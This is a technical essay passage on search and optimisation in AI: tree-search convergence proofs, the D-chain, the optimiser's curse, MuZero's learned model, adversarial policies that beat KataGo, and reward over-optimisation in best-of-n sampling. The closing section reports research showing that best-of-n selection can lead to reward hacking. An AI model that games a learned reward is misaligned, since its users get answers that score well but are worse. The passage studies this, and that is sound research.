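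Two search methods can generate the same number of tokens but use different amounts of compute. Suppose a language model and a scorer have 7 billion parameters each, and the language model writes 20,000 tokens. In best-of-n sampling, the scorer reads each token once, and the total is $5.6\times10^{14}$ operations. A tree search might write the same text in 200 steps and have the scorer reread an average of 500 tokens after each one. The scorer then reads 100,000 tokens, and the total is $1.68\times10^{15}$ operations, three times as many. Storing earlier calculations could reduce the difference.

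### Running simulations in parallel

Tree search can also be slow to return an answer, because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones, whereas best-of-n sampling can generate all its solutions at once. In *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) run several simulations of the same tree in parallel. When choosing a branch, the program adds the number of simulations still in progress on each branch to that branch's visit count. This lowers the branch's exploration bonus, so the next simulation is more likely to go elsewhere.

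The program also stops searches that are unlikely to succeed. It scores a solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, none of which is above 1, so further steps can never raise the product. For example, steps scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give a product of 0.288, so no continuation can reach a threshold of 0.3. The program can stop when every open branch is below the threshold. This happened in only about 5 per cent of searches on MATH500, so Kim and colleagues relaxed the rule to ignore branches whose first step scored poorly. Such branches rarely recover, though some might. The program gives the saved compute to other users' unfinished searches.

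The full system reduced 99th-percentile latency by a factor of up to 2.83 compared with running simulations one after another. It also handled up to 2.44 times as many requests in the same time, without losing accuracy. Kim and colleagues state that tree search with a good scorer is consistently more accurate than best-of-n sampling, but the results of Cinquin, Miyamoto and their colleagues do not support such a general claim.

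### Is a long chain of thought direct optimisation?

Reasoning models such as R1 write a long *chain of thought* before they answer, and longer chains often lead to better answers. These models do not run a tree search, so it is debatable whether writing such a chain counts as direct optimisation.

One argument for calling a chain of reasoning direct optimisation is that it can contain the same operations as a search. On the ticket problem, a model might write that two adults would give a total of £41, reject this, and find that three give £44. The model has then compared alternatives against an objective while answering. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how models trained on records of tree searches can learn to carry out a similar process within a single chain.

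The argument against is that a learned policy produces every token. No program outside the network lists the alternatives, records their scores or ensures that the best one is chosen. A long chain may also follow a single line of reasoning, which adds computation without comparing alternatives. Even when the text contains a comparison, the network may have reached its answer in some other way.

An experiment with early reasoning models suggests that they explore, but less systematically than a search program. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), models had to discover new elements by combining known ones. R1 repeated old combinations less often than ordinary language models and came close to human performance, but it tried more unsuccessful new combinations than people or OpenAI's o1 did.

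Under the definition used for tree search, whether a chain of thought counts as direct optimisation depends on the chain. Testing candidate answers against the conditions of the problem is direct optimisation, even if the model learned to do so in training. Recalling a standard method and applying it is mostly amortised optimisation. Best-of-n sampling is a clearer case of direct optimisation, because it always compares complete solutions, however the model produced each one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes sampling and tree search as searching over possible solutions, not as training.

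*Efficient and Trainable Language Model Test-Time Scaling via Local Branch Routing* (Yin, Jin et al., 2026) adds a small search at each token of a reasoning chain. It takes three candidate tokens, runs the language model one step further on each, and uses a small learned network to choose between the results. On MATH500, a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters got 66.7 per cent right after ordinary reinforcement learning and 75.0 per cent with this method. Looking two tokens ahead raised the score only to 75.5 per cent.

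Both versions could output at most 4,096 tokens, but the branching version also ran the model on candidates that it then discarded, so the two did not use equal compute. Miyamoto and colleagues turned off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode to save tokens, so they compared tree search with short solutions sampled many times. Their results do not show whether a long chain would have used the same compute better.

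### What is known about deployed models

A developer can use tree search to train a model that later answers without searching, as in DeepSearch. Knowing how a company trained its model is therefore not enough to tell whether the model searches when someone uses it.

DeepSeek's public account of dropping tree search for R1 dates from January 2025 and does not cover later DeepSeek models or those of other companies. DeepSeek also released R1, so anyone who runs it can add best-of-n sampling or a tree search around it. AlphaProof's use of tree search is well documented, but AlphaProof is a specialised theorem prover, not a general assistant.

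The answer a user sees gives little indication of whether the service used search to produce it. A service could write twenty chains of thought, discard nineteen and show the one left, and the text would look the same as if it had written only one. Outsiders therefore depend on what developers disclose about how they run their models. The long waiting times that Kim and colleagues measured give companies a reason to avoid tree search in everyday products, but they are not evidence of what any particular company does.

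## Why an unlimited budget leads to exact maximisation

Millidge's claim about direct optimisers concerns a search that never has to stop, and it is true of Monte Carlo tree search under certain conditions. The reasoning is simple, but a proof published in 2006 had a gap that took thirteen years to repair.

### The argument from the leaves upwards

Some games always end after a limited number of turns and have a limited number of moves in each position. If a program has the exact rules of such a game, and its selection rule never permanently stops selecting any move, then a search that runs forever adds every position to the tree and visits each one infinitely often.

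In a position one move from the end, every action leads immediately to a payoff. As trials accumulate, each action's mean payoff approaches its true value. The selection rule then gives the best action a growing share of the visits, so the position's mean payoff approaches that action's value.

The same thing happens one level higher. The positions below now have means close to their optimal values, so the program can identify the action that leads to the best of them and takes it increasingly often. This argument applies at every level up to the root, so the program reaches the same result as backward induction, but by sampling.

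In the single-player A/B game, for example, node B offers a choice between b1, worth 0, and b2, worth 1. Under UCB1, b1 gets about 11 of the first 1,000 visits to B and about 27 of the first million, so B's mean rises from 0.989 to 0.99997. It never reaches 1, but exact maximisation only requires estimates good enough to put the best action first. The program correctly chooses B once B's mean is reliably above A's value of 0.6.

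The argument depends on five conditions.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Each position has finitely many actions | The program may never try the best one |
| The game ends, or later rewards count for less and less | The total reward may have no finite value to estimate |
| The model is exact | The search finds the best action in the model, which may be a poor one in reality |
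| The program keeps trying every action | A few unlucky results can exclude the best action for good |
| The search reaches the end, or the evaluator is exact | The evaluator's errors stay in the estimates, however many simulations the program runs |

AlphaZero's selection rule meets the fourth condition if the network gives every action a prior above zero, because the bonus of a neglected action grows without limit. Grill and colleagues showed that the visits then concentrate on the action with the highest estimated value. The induction completes the argument by showing that the estimates become correct.

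Exact maximisation does not require a particular rollout policy. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) point out in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* that the policy stops mattering once the tree is complete, because there are no unexplored positions left to start a rollout from.

### The proof of 2006 and its gap

Kocsis and Szepesvári made this argument for UCT. For problems with a fixed horizon $D$, they claimed that after $n$ simulations the average payoff at the root differs from the optimal value by an amount of order $(\log n)/n$, and that the probability of choosing a wrong action falls to zero as a power of $n$. With a horizon of one, this is an ordinary bandit problem. For longer horizons, they assumed that the result held for trees of depth $D-1$ and extended it by one level.

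That step requires the averages below to converge and the exploration bonus to be large enough to cover the errors in those averages. For a slot machine, UCB1's bonus is large enough because the payoffs are independent, which makes large errors exponentially unlikely. The payoffs at a position inside a tree are not independent, since they depend on the program's earlier results from the positions below. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that a lemma in the original proof assumes a form of independence that these payoffs lack, so the step from one level to the next doesn't follow.

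The property the proof needs is probably false. Shah and colleagues cite earlier results showing that, under UCB, the probability of a large error does not fall exponentially with the number of visits, even for ordinary slot machines. Suppose the best machine fails $k$ times in a row at the start. The probability of this shrinks exponentially with $k$. But the bonus grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits, so the time until the program tries the machine again grows exponentially with $k$. The probability that the average is still badly wrong after $n$ visits therefore falls only as a power of $n$.

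The gap affects the claimed speed of convergence more than the convergence itself. Chang argues that UCT still finds the optimal value in the limit, because it tries every action infinitely often in every state it can reach. He adds that nobody has formally stated this result.

### A larger exploration bonus

Shah and colleagues repaired the proof by changing the algorithm. Leaving out constants, they replaced the bonus

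$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\frac{t^{1/4}}{s^{1/2}},$$

where $t$ is the number of visits to the position and $s$ is the number of times the program has tried the action there. The new bonus grows faster with $t$, so the program returns sooner to an action that started badly. The table compares the two at node B of the A/B game.

| Visits to B | Visits to b1, logarithmic bonus | Mean of B | Visits to b1, new bonus | Mean of B |
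|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.989 | 23 | 0.977 |
| 1,000,000 | 27 | 0.99997 | 940 | 0.9991 |

The extra exploration makes the average less accurate. The search tries an action worth $\Delta$ less than the best one roughly $\sqrt t/\Delta^2$ times, which lowers the average by about $1/(\Delta\sqrt t)$. The error therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many simulations.

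The repaired proof assumes only that the probability of a large error at the leaves falls as a power of the error's size. If this is true at one level, it is also true at the level above, but with a weaker guarantee, so the guarantee at the leaves must be strong enough to remain useful at the root. One of the proof's constants must be above 2 at the top level, and at each level below it must be four times as large plus one. By the tenth level, it must exceed 600,000. Independent, bounded payoffs at the leaves can satisfy even this requirement, but the theorem gives little idea of how many simulations a deep search needs.

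Shah and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero's bonus, proportional to $\sqrt t/s$, also grows as a power of $t$ rather than logarithmically.

Their theorem covers problems with finitely many actions, bounded rewards and no chance events after an action. It also assumes a single best action, and Chang objects that planning problems often have several optimal policies. A tie does not make the decision worse, because each of the tied best actions is an exact maximiser.

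Chang also shows why the rate of convergence can be misleading. His alternative treats each complete policy as one slot machine and applies UCB1 to the whole set. The payoffs of each machine are then independent, so the error provably shrinks as $(\ln n)/n$, which is eventually much faster than $1/\sqrt n$. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the horizon. His example, with two actions and fifteen steps, has up to 32,768 plans. If we insert his figures into the two bounds and ignore any further constants, the alternative's bound becomes the smaller one only after about 480 million simulations.

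### Why the search must also get deeper

The main result of Shah and colleagues is a bound on the error at the root:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_n(s)\big]-V^*(s)\Big|\;\le\;\gamma^H\varepsilon_0+O\big(n^{-1/2}\big).$$

$\hat V_n(s)$ is the estimated value of state $s$ after $n$ simulations, and $V^*(s)$ is its optimal value. $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $H$ is the depth of the search, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error the evaluator makes at that depth.

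More simulations reduce only the second term. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an evaluator that can be wrong by 1, a search fixed at depth ten may converge to an estimate that is wrong by 0.35, even with infinitely many simulations. An unlimited budget leads to exact maximisation only if the program also uses it to search deeper, and the number of simulations must then grow fast enough to cover the larger tree.

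Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search keeps adding nodes at the bottom of the tree, so in a game that ends, it eventually reaches the end of every line of play and no longer needs the evaluator.

A better evaluator also reduces the first term, which is how AlphaZero's training loop improves a search of limited depth. Shah and colleagues prove that such a loop converges when the learner estimates a state's value from nearby states it has already searched. To get every estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the loop needs about $\varepsilon^{-(4+d)}$ samples, where $d$ is the number of coordinates that describe a state. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes 128 times as many samples with three coordinates, and about 16,000 times as many with ten. They show that no method can do much better without further assumptions about the problem. The result does not cover neural networks, which may generalise better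 than this simple learner.

### Random outcomes

The repaired theorem covered only actions with deterministic results, though Shah and colleagues sketched how to extend it to random ones. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann, 2024) gave a guarantee for random transitions, using an algorithm that backs up a power mean. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) then extended Shah and colleagues' theorem to random transitions.

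At each decision, the program first chooses an action, and then one of several next states is drawn at random with fixed probabilities. Because these draws are independent, each next state's share of the visits soon comes close to its probability. If the estimates for the next states converge, so does their weighted average, and the earlier proof covers the choice between actions.

Cömer and colleagues illustrate the result on FrozenLake, a small grid world in which moves can have random results. Over ten runs, the average loss and the variation between runs both fell as the number of simulations increased. They add that a user who knows the difference in value between the best and second-best actions can calculate how many simulations are enough for a given accuracy. This difference is hard to know in advance, because the purpose of the search is to compare those actions.

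Chang points out that rare outcomes can make convergence much slower. Suppose an action usually gains 1 but loses 20,000 in one case out of 10,000, so its average is about −1. A program that tries it 1,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the loss. The theorem still holds, but the action looks safe until the program has seen the loss often enough.

Other proofs relax further conditions. Dam shows that his method for continuous actions also converges when transitions are random. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) gives a guarantee for programs that merge identical states reached by different routes. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) follows the same two steps, first for a single bandit problem and then for a whole tree, with an objective that accounts for risk.

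### The D-chain

None of these theorems rules out extremely slow convergence. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), Coquelin and Munos constructed a simple problem, now called the D-chain, to show how slow it can be.

A player has up to $D$ chances to stop or continue. With $D=4$, the reward is 0.75 for stopping at once, 0.5 for stopping after one step, 0.25 after two steps and 0 after three. A player who continues all four times gets 1. The best plan is therefore to continue every time, even though the reward for stopping falls with each step until the end.

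This structure misleads a search that relies on averages. Until the search first reaches the end of the chain, every payoff it has found further along is at least $1/D$ lower than the payoff for stopping now. Only the exploration bonus can make the search continue, and to reach the end, the bonus must do this $D$ times in a row within a single simulation.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, calculate how many simulations this takes with the bonus $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$, which has the same form as in the repaired theorem. Let $m_d$ be the number of simulations that have passed through the position after $d$ steps when the program is about to reach the end for the first time. For the program to continue from the position before it, the bonus for continuing must be at least $1/D$:

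$$\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m_d}}\ge\frac1D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{d-1}\ge\Big(\frac{m_d}{D^2}\Big)^2.$$

Each position needs the square of the number of visits the next one needs, divided by $D^2$. The full condition is slightly stricter because stopping also has a bonus. The table applies the full condition to a chain of 25 steps, starting from the far end.

| Steps already taken | Simulations that must have come this far |
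|---|---|
| 24 | 1 |
| 20 | 33 |
| 15 | about 2,100 |
| 10 | about 1.2 million |
| 8 | about 1 billion |
| 7 | about 3 trillion |
| 6 | more than $10^{19}$ |

For the whole chain, Orseau and Munos give a minimum of $2^{1024}$ simulations, a number with 309 digits. An exhaustive search of a complete tree of the same depth takes about $2^{25}$ steps, or 34 million, which a computer can do quickly. Their general formula gives a much looser lower bound of $2^{16}$ at this depth, but applying the condition level by level takes the total above $2^{1024}$.

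Coquelin and Munos had already claimed growth of this kind, giving $10^{156{,}837}$ simulations for twenty steps, but their proof contained a mistake. Squaring the inequality repeatedly also squares the divisor, so its exponents should add up as $1+2+4+\dots$, but they wrote $1+2+3+\dots$. With the right exponents, the divisor outgrows the rest and the bound becomes useless. Orseau and Munos avoid this by using a simpler fact for the last part of the chain, that each position needs at least twice as many visits as the next, and squaring only once the numbers are large enough.

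The original UCT does even worse. With its logarithmic bonus, the number of visits a position needs grows exponentially with the number the next position needs. For a chain of sixteen steps, where the complete tree has 65,536 final positions, Orseau and Munos give a minimum of $e^{e^{25}}$ simulations, a number with about 31 billion digits.

#### AlphaZero's rule on the same chain

AlphaZero's selection rule also has this problem. For twenty steps and an exploration constant of 4, Orseau and Munos say it needs at least $2^{2048}$ simulations, while exhaustive search needs about a million steps. They assume a uniform prior, so the network gives stopping and continuing a probability of one half each. A network that had learned to favour continuing could reach the end far sooner, and one that favoured stopping would take longer.

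They also assume that the program can take the same exit repeatedly. In a deterministic game, repeating an exit is useless because the payoff will be the same. A program that marked each exit as finished would try each of the longer chain's 25 exits once and reach the end in its twenty-sixth simulation. Orseau and Munos therefore suggest a version with an infinite tree and no end states, where the program cannot use this shortcut.

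#### Safer selection rules

Coquelin and Munos describe UCT as "over-optimistic" because its scores can be lower than a position's true value, which leads it to neglect good branches that start badly. One rule they propose to avoid this uses a much larger bonus near the root. Another, Flat-UCB, calculates an upper bound for every final position and gives each earlier position the highest bound among its children.

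Both rules limit the loss to an amount that grows exponentially with depth, instead of doubly exponentially or worse, but they give up much of UCT's speed on easier problems. If one branch contained only wins and the other only losses, UCT would favour the winning branch almost immediately, while the rule with the larger bonus would try both almost equally often for a time that grows exponentially with depth. UCT is faster here because it relies on early results, but it can lose an enormous amount of time when those results are unrepresentative.

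### Exact maximisation in solved games

For some games, programs have reached exact maximisation with a finite amount of computing. One of the largest of these games is checkers (draughts), which has about $5\times10^{20}$ possible positions. The University of Alberta (2007) announced that the game is a draw with perfect play by both sides.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solving a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved if the result of perfect play is known but not how to achieve it, as with Hex on large boards. It is weakly solved if a strategy from the starting position is also known, and strongly solved if the result is known for every position. The table for the game with the counters strongly solves it for piles of up to five. Checkers is weakly solved, so the program can get at least a draw from the starting position against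 any opponent, with either colour.

The team worked backwards from the end of the game to build a database of exact results for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. A second program worked forwards from the start and chose positions that still needed a proof. For each one, alpha-beta search usually looked 17 to 23 moves ahead, counting each side's turn as a move. If this did not settle the result, the team used *proof-number search*, which first examines the positions that seem easiest to prove. A line ended when it reached a position in the endgame database, so the search needed no estimates at the leaves.

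The team could leave out most of the game. It had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves. The forward search covered about $10^{14}$ positions, or one in five million possible positions. Even so, the project took 18 years, with a break of about five years while the team waited for faster computers.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not use Monte Carlo tree search. Its averages can make a result more and more likely but, unlike alpha-beta search, do not prove it. The finished program stores about ten million positions from the top of the proof. When a game goes beyond them, the program still has to search at decision time, taking about two minutes to connect the position to the database.

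Other solved games include Connect Four, with about $10^{14}$ positions, and the African board game awari, with about $10^{12}$.

### AIXI, a planner without limits

A program that solves a game is given the rules. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, extends exact maximisation to an environment whose rules are unknown. The only assumption is that some computer program could produce everything the agent observes.

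At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. Veness and colleagues give the rule for choosing the action as

$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_tr_t}\dots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\dots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum runs over every program $q$ that would have produced the agent's whole history so far, followed by the imagined future, in response to the agent's actions. Each extra bit in a program's length $\ell(q)$ halves its weight, so a program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The rest of the formula is backward induction for a single agent over $m$ further steps.

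AIXI exactly maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, which may be wrong at first but improve with experience. If the shortest description of the true environment has $K$ bits, the expected squared errors of AIXI's predictions add up to at most $K\ln2$, however long it lives. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most 693, so its predictions must become accurate in the long run. AIXI learns this from observations, which more computing power cannot replace.

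No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs in the sum never finish and no general method can identify all of them. A computer can only approximate AIXI's choices, though it can get closer the longer it runs. Veness and colleagues therefore treat AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour rather than an algorithm.

#### MC-AIXI

Veness and colleagues built a practical approximation, MC-AIXI, by replacing the two parts of the formula that cannot be computed. One was the full calculation over possible futures, which they replaced with a version of UCT. With four actions, sixteen possible combinations of observation and reward, and ten steps, this calculation would cover about $10^{18}$ futures, whereas the tree search samples only some of them. Each node stands for a history of actions and observations, as in POMCP.

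They replaced the sum over all programs with *context tree weighting*, which predicts each bit of the next observation from the bits that came before. One simple model might look only at the last bit if it is 1, and at the last two bits if it is 0. For each of these contexts, the model counts how often a 0 or a 1 came next. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it predicts a 1 with probability

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

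With one zero and three ones, this is 0.7. Context tree weighting averages the predictions of all such models that look back at most $D$ bits, and gives simpler models more weight, as AIXI does. Calculating the average one model at a time would take about $2^{2^D}$ steps, or about 4 billion for $D=5$. The algorithm shares work between models, so it needs about $D$ steps per bit.

Because the search uses this averaged model, it also accounts for the agent's uncertainty. It can recommend an action that reveals more about the environment if the information would raise the expected reward. A shorter account, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), reports "encouraging results" on several problems with random events and partly hidden states. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) calls MC-AIXI the first practical approximation of AIXI and extends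 its learning method so that users can add background knowledge more easily.

Veness and colleagues state that their search converges to the best action, but they rely on the 2006 proof, which has a gap. With a polynomial bonus, the later results for random transitions should apply to the search, because the history determines the probability of each next observation. Even then, unlimited simulations would find only the best action according to models that use the last $D$ bits of history, so MC-AIXI would still differ from AIXI. If a reward depends on anything earlier, the search cannot account for it, however long it runs.

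### What "with enough compute" means

Millidge's claim is correct for a problem that meets the five conditions. With enough simulations, the chance of a wrong choice stays below whatever risk of error the user is willing to accept. But the user usually cannot calculate how many simulations are enough, and the search results do not show when the program has run that many.

The same guarantee applies to much weaker methods. Kocsis and Szepesvári's tests on artificial games included random sampling that backs up the maximum instead of the average. Unlike random sampling with plain averages, this method would eventually find the right move, but it made more mistakes at the budgets they tested. Convergence in the limit is therefore poor evidence that a method chooses well on a practical budget.

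Chess programs have nowhere near such a budget. At Stockfish's 2017 speed, alpha-beta search of a full game would take more than $10^{46}$ years, even with perfect move ordering. How well a chess program plays within a minute depends mostly on its evaluator and which moves it searches first, and the convergence proofs don't establish how good either is.

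## What is maximised when the model or the objective is wrong

The proofs that tree search finds the best action assume an exact model, and "best" means best under the given objective. Outside board games, a program often has a learned model and an objective that only approximates what its users want. The effect of more search then depends on whether the error is in the model or the objective.

| Error | Example in the game with the counters | Effect of more search |
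|---|---|---|
| In the model | The program does not know that players may also take three | It finds the best move under the wrong rules |
| In the evaluator | The search stops early and misjudges the remaining pile | A deeper search replaces the estimate with the real result |
| In the objective | Taking the last counter now loses, but the program still scores it as a win | It gets better at losing |

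Unlimited search is guaranteed to remove only the evaluator's error, and only if the model is exact and the search reaches the end of the game. With discounting, this error also shrinks as the cut-off moves further away, as in Shah and colleagues' bound. Simulating with a wrong model only produces more of its predictions, so correcting the model takes observations of the real environment. A wrong objective is harder to detect, because a program can score highly and predict every consequence correctly while doing something nobody wanted.

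### The optimiser's curse

Errors matter more when a program chooses the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Choosing the highest estimate favours good options, but also options that happen to be overestimated.

Suppose several options are all worth zero, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The expected overestimate for the option with the highest estimate is then the expected maximum of the noise.

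| Number of options | Expected overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 |

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that reproduces these figures to within about 0.01:

$$\big(0.2069\ln(\ln n)+0.942\big)^4.$$

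The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options $n$. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, a bound that *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* uses to show that extra options have a diminishing effect.

The curse also weakens when one option is clearly better. In a later correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give results for three options with equally spaced true values. With a spacing of 1, the program picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. With a spacing of 3, it picks the best option 98 per cent of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07. The original paper gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for a spacing of 1 because of a simulation error.

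In tree search, repeated rollouts reduce this kind of noise. Averaging 100 independent rollouts per option cuts the standard deviation to a tenth, so with 100 equal options the overestimate falls from 2.51 to 0.25. But a value network normally returns the same number each time it evaluates a position, so repeating the evaluation does not help. The search has to look further ahead, where the network's errors may be different.

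A Bayesian correction moves each estimate towards the prior mean. If true values vary around zero with variance $\tau^2$ and an estimate's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the correction multiplies the estimate by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, the fraction used in Oren and colleagues' search rule. With $\tau^2=1$, an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 becomes 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 becomes 1.6, so their order reverses. If all options have the same error variance, the correction shrinks the estimates but keeps their order.

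*Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a related distinction for randomised experiments between overestimating the value of the chosen option and regret, the loss from not choosing the best one. For a program that only has to choose a move, regret is the relevant measure. Overestimating one of several equally good moves does no harm at the root, but it matters inside the tree, where the program compares the inflated value with the values of other branches.

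### Planning in MuZero's learned model

Learned models tend to have larger errors in situations their training data did not cover. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured this in three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. The researchers trained 30 MuZero programs on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout. They compared the rewards that MuZero's model predicted for a given sequence of actions with those from the real simulator.

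When the program chose its own actions, the model's predictions were accurate one or two steps ahead. The error grew with the number of steps, up to ten in the first two tasks and five in Breakout. The team then tried every sequence of eight actions with the pole and four in the other two tasks. The model's error was larger for sequences the program was less likely to take.

This limits what planning can discover, because the search won't favour a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better. In the pole and landing tasks, models saved early in training made large errors when evaluating policies that the same programs learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

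To see how these errors affect decisions, He and colleagues removed the value network and estimated leaf values with random rollouts inside the model. They also replaced the learned prior with a uniform one, so that the search could freely try unusual actions. With the learned model, this search worked to some extent in the pole task, though much worse than with the real simulator, and it failed completely in the other two tasks.

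With the learned prior restored, search with enough simulations outperformed the policy network in the pole and landing tasks. In Breakout, more simulations helped, but search never outperformed the policy network alone. Besides saving time, the prior keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In the pole task, the measured prediction errors along simulated paths were smaller when the learned prior guided the search.

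These experiments deliberately left out MuZero's value network, so they do not measure how well the complete program plays. But the original MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, found a similar limit in the complete program. In Atari games, performance improved up to about 100 simulations per move and then declined slightly. In Go, it kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training. The paper attributes the difference to the model probably being less accurate in Atari.

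### Adversarial play against KataGo

KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, searches with the exact rules and the right objective, so its weaknesses come from its learned networks and limited search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to find these weaknesses. The opponent could not see the parameters of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position, and it did so in its own tree search to predict KataGo's replies.

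The opponent's most successful strategy is to lead KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which the opponent then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Amateurs can beat the opponent, and training it took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

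The table shows how often this opponent beat the same KataGo network at different search budgets.

| KataGo's search per move | Opponent's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so either could be off by more than ten percentage points. Even so, search helped far less than one might expect from a program that was already superhuman at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits took more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

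The failure is consistent with the convergence argument, because an unlimited search would eventually find the capture and avoid it. With any practical amount of search, however, KataGo's networks determine which lines the search examines and how it scores them, and the networks misevaluate the ring until the capture is close.

People can also exploit the weakness easily. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones.

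#### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer began adding hand-written examples of the ring to its training in December 2022. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training the opponent and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network KataGo uses.

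| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in training, May 2023 version | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same version | the same attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Examples in training, December 2023 version | new attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Examples in training, May 2024 version | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | opponent from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
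| Nine rounds of training | separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| The same version | the same opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The best evidence for search as a defence comes from the separately trained opponent, whose win rate fell from 81 to 4 per cent when the number of visits increased eightfold. But the opponent from the last round still won 42 per cent of games at a much larger budget, and training it took only 26 per cent of the computation used for the defended program.

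Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against one fixed attack is easy, but that such defences generalise poorly to new attacks. They suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that always plays an equally strong copy of itself may never face an opponent that plays badly in the particular way that exposes its mistake.

### Selecting answers with a learned reward

In language models, the objective itself is often a learned approximation. If the reward model used in best-of-$n$ sampling overrates some bad answers, a larger $n$ makes it more likely that the sample will include one.

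For example, suppose 999 in 1,000 answers have normally distributed quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1 in 1,000 have a true quality of −5 but a score of 10.

| Answers sampled | Chance of a bad answer winning | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.22 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.51 | −1.97 |

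In *reward over-optimisation*, the score keeps rising while the true quality first rises and then falls. This can do more damage than the optimiser's curse, in which the chosen option is merely less good than it looks.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large reward model stand in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, selected answers with the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. For best-of-$n$, they fitted the true score with

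$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

The distance $d$ measures how far selection moves the answers from what the language model would normally write, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at about 1,400 samples.

Later theory supports this pattern. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-$n$ sampling can lead to reward hacking when $n$ is too large, and proposes a more cautious selection rule that avoids this decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the same rise and fall for a broad class of selection methods.

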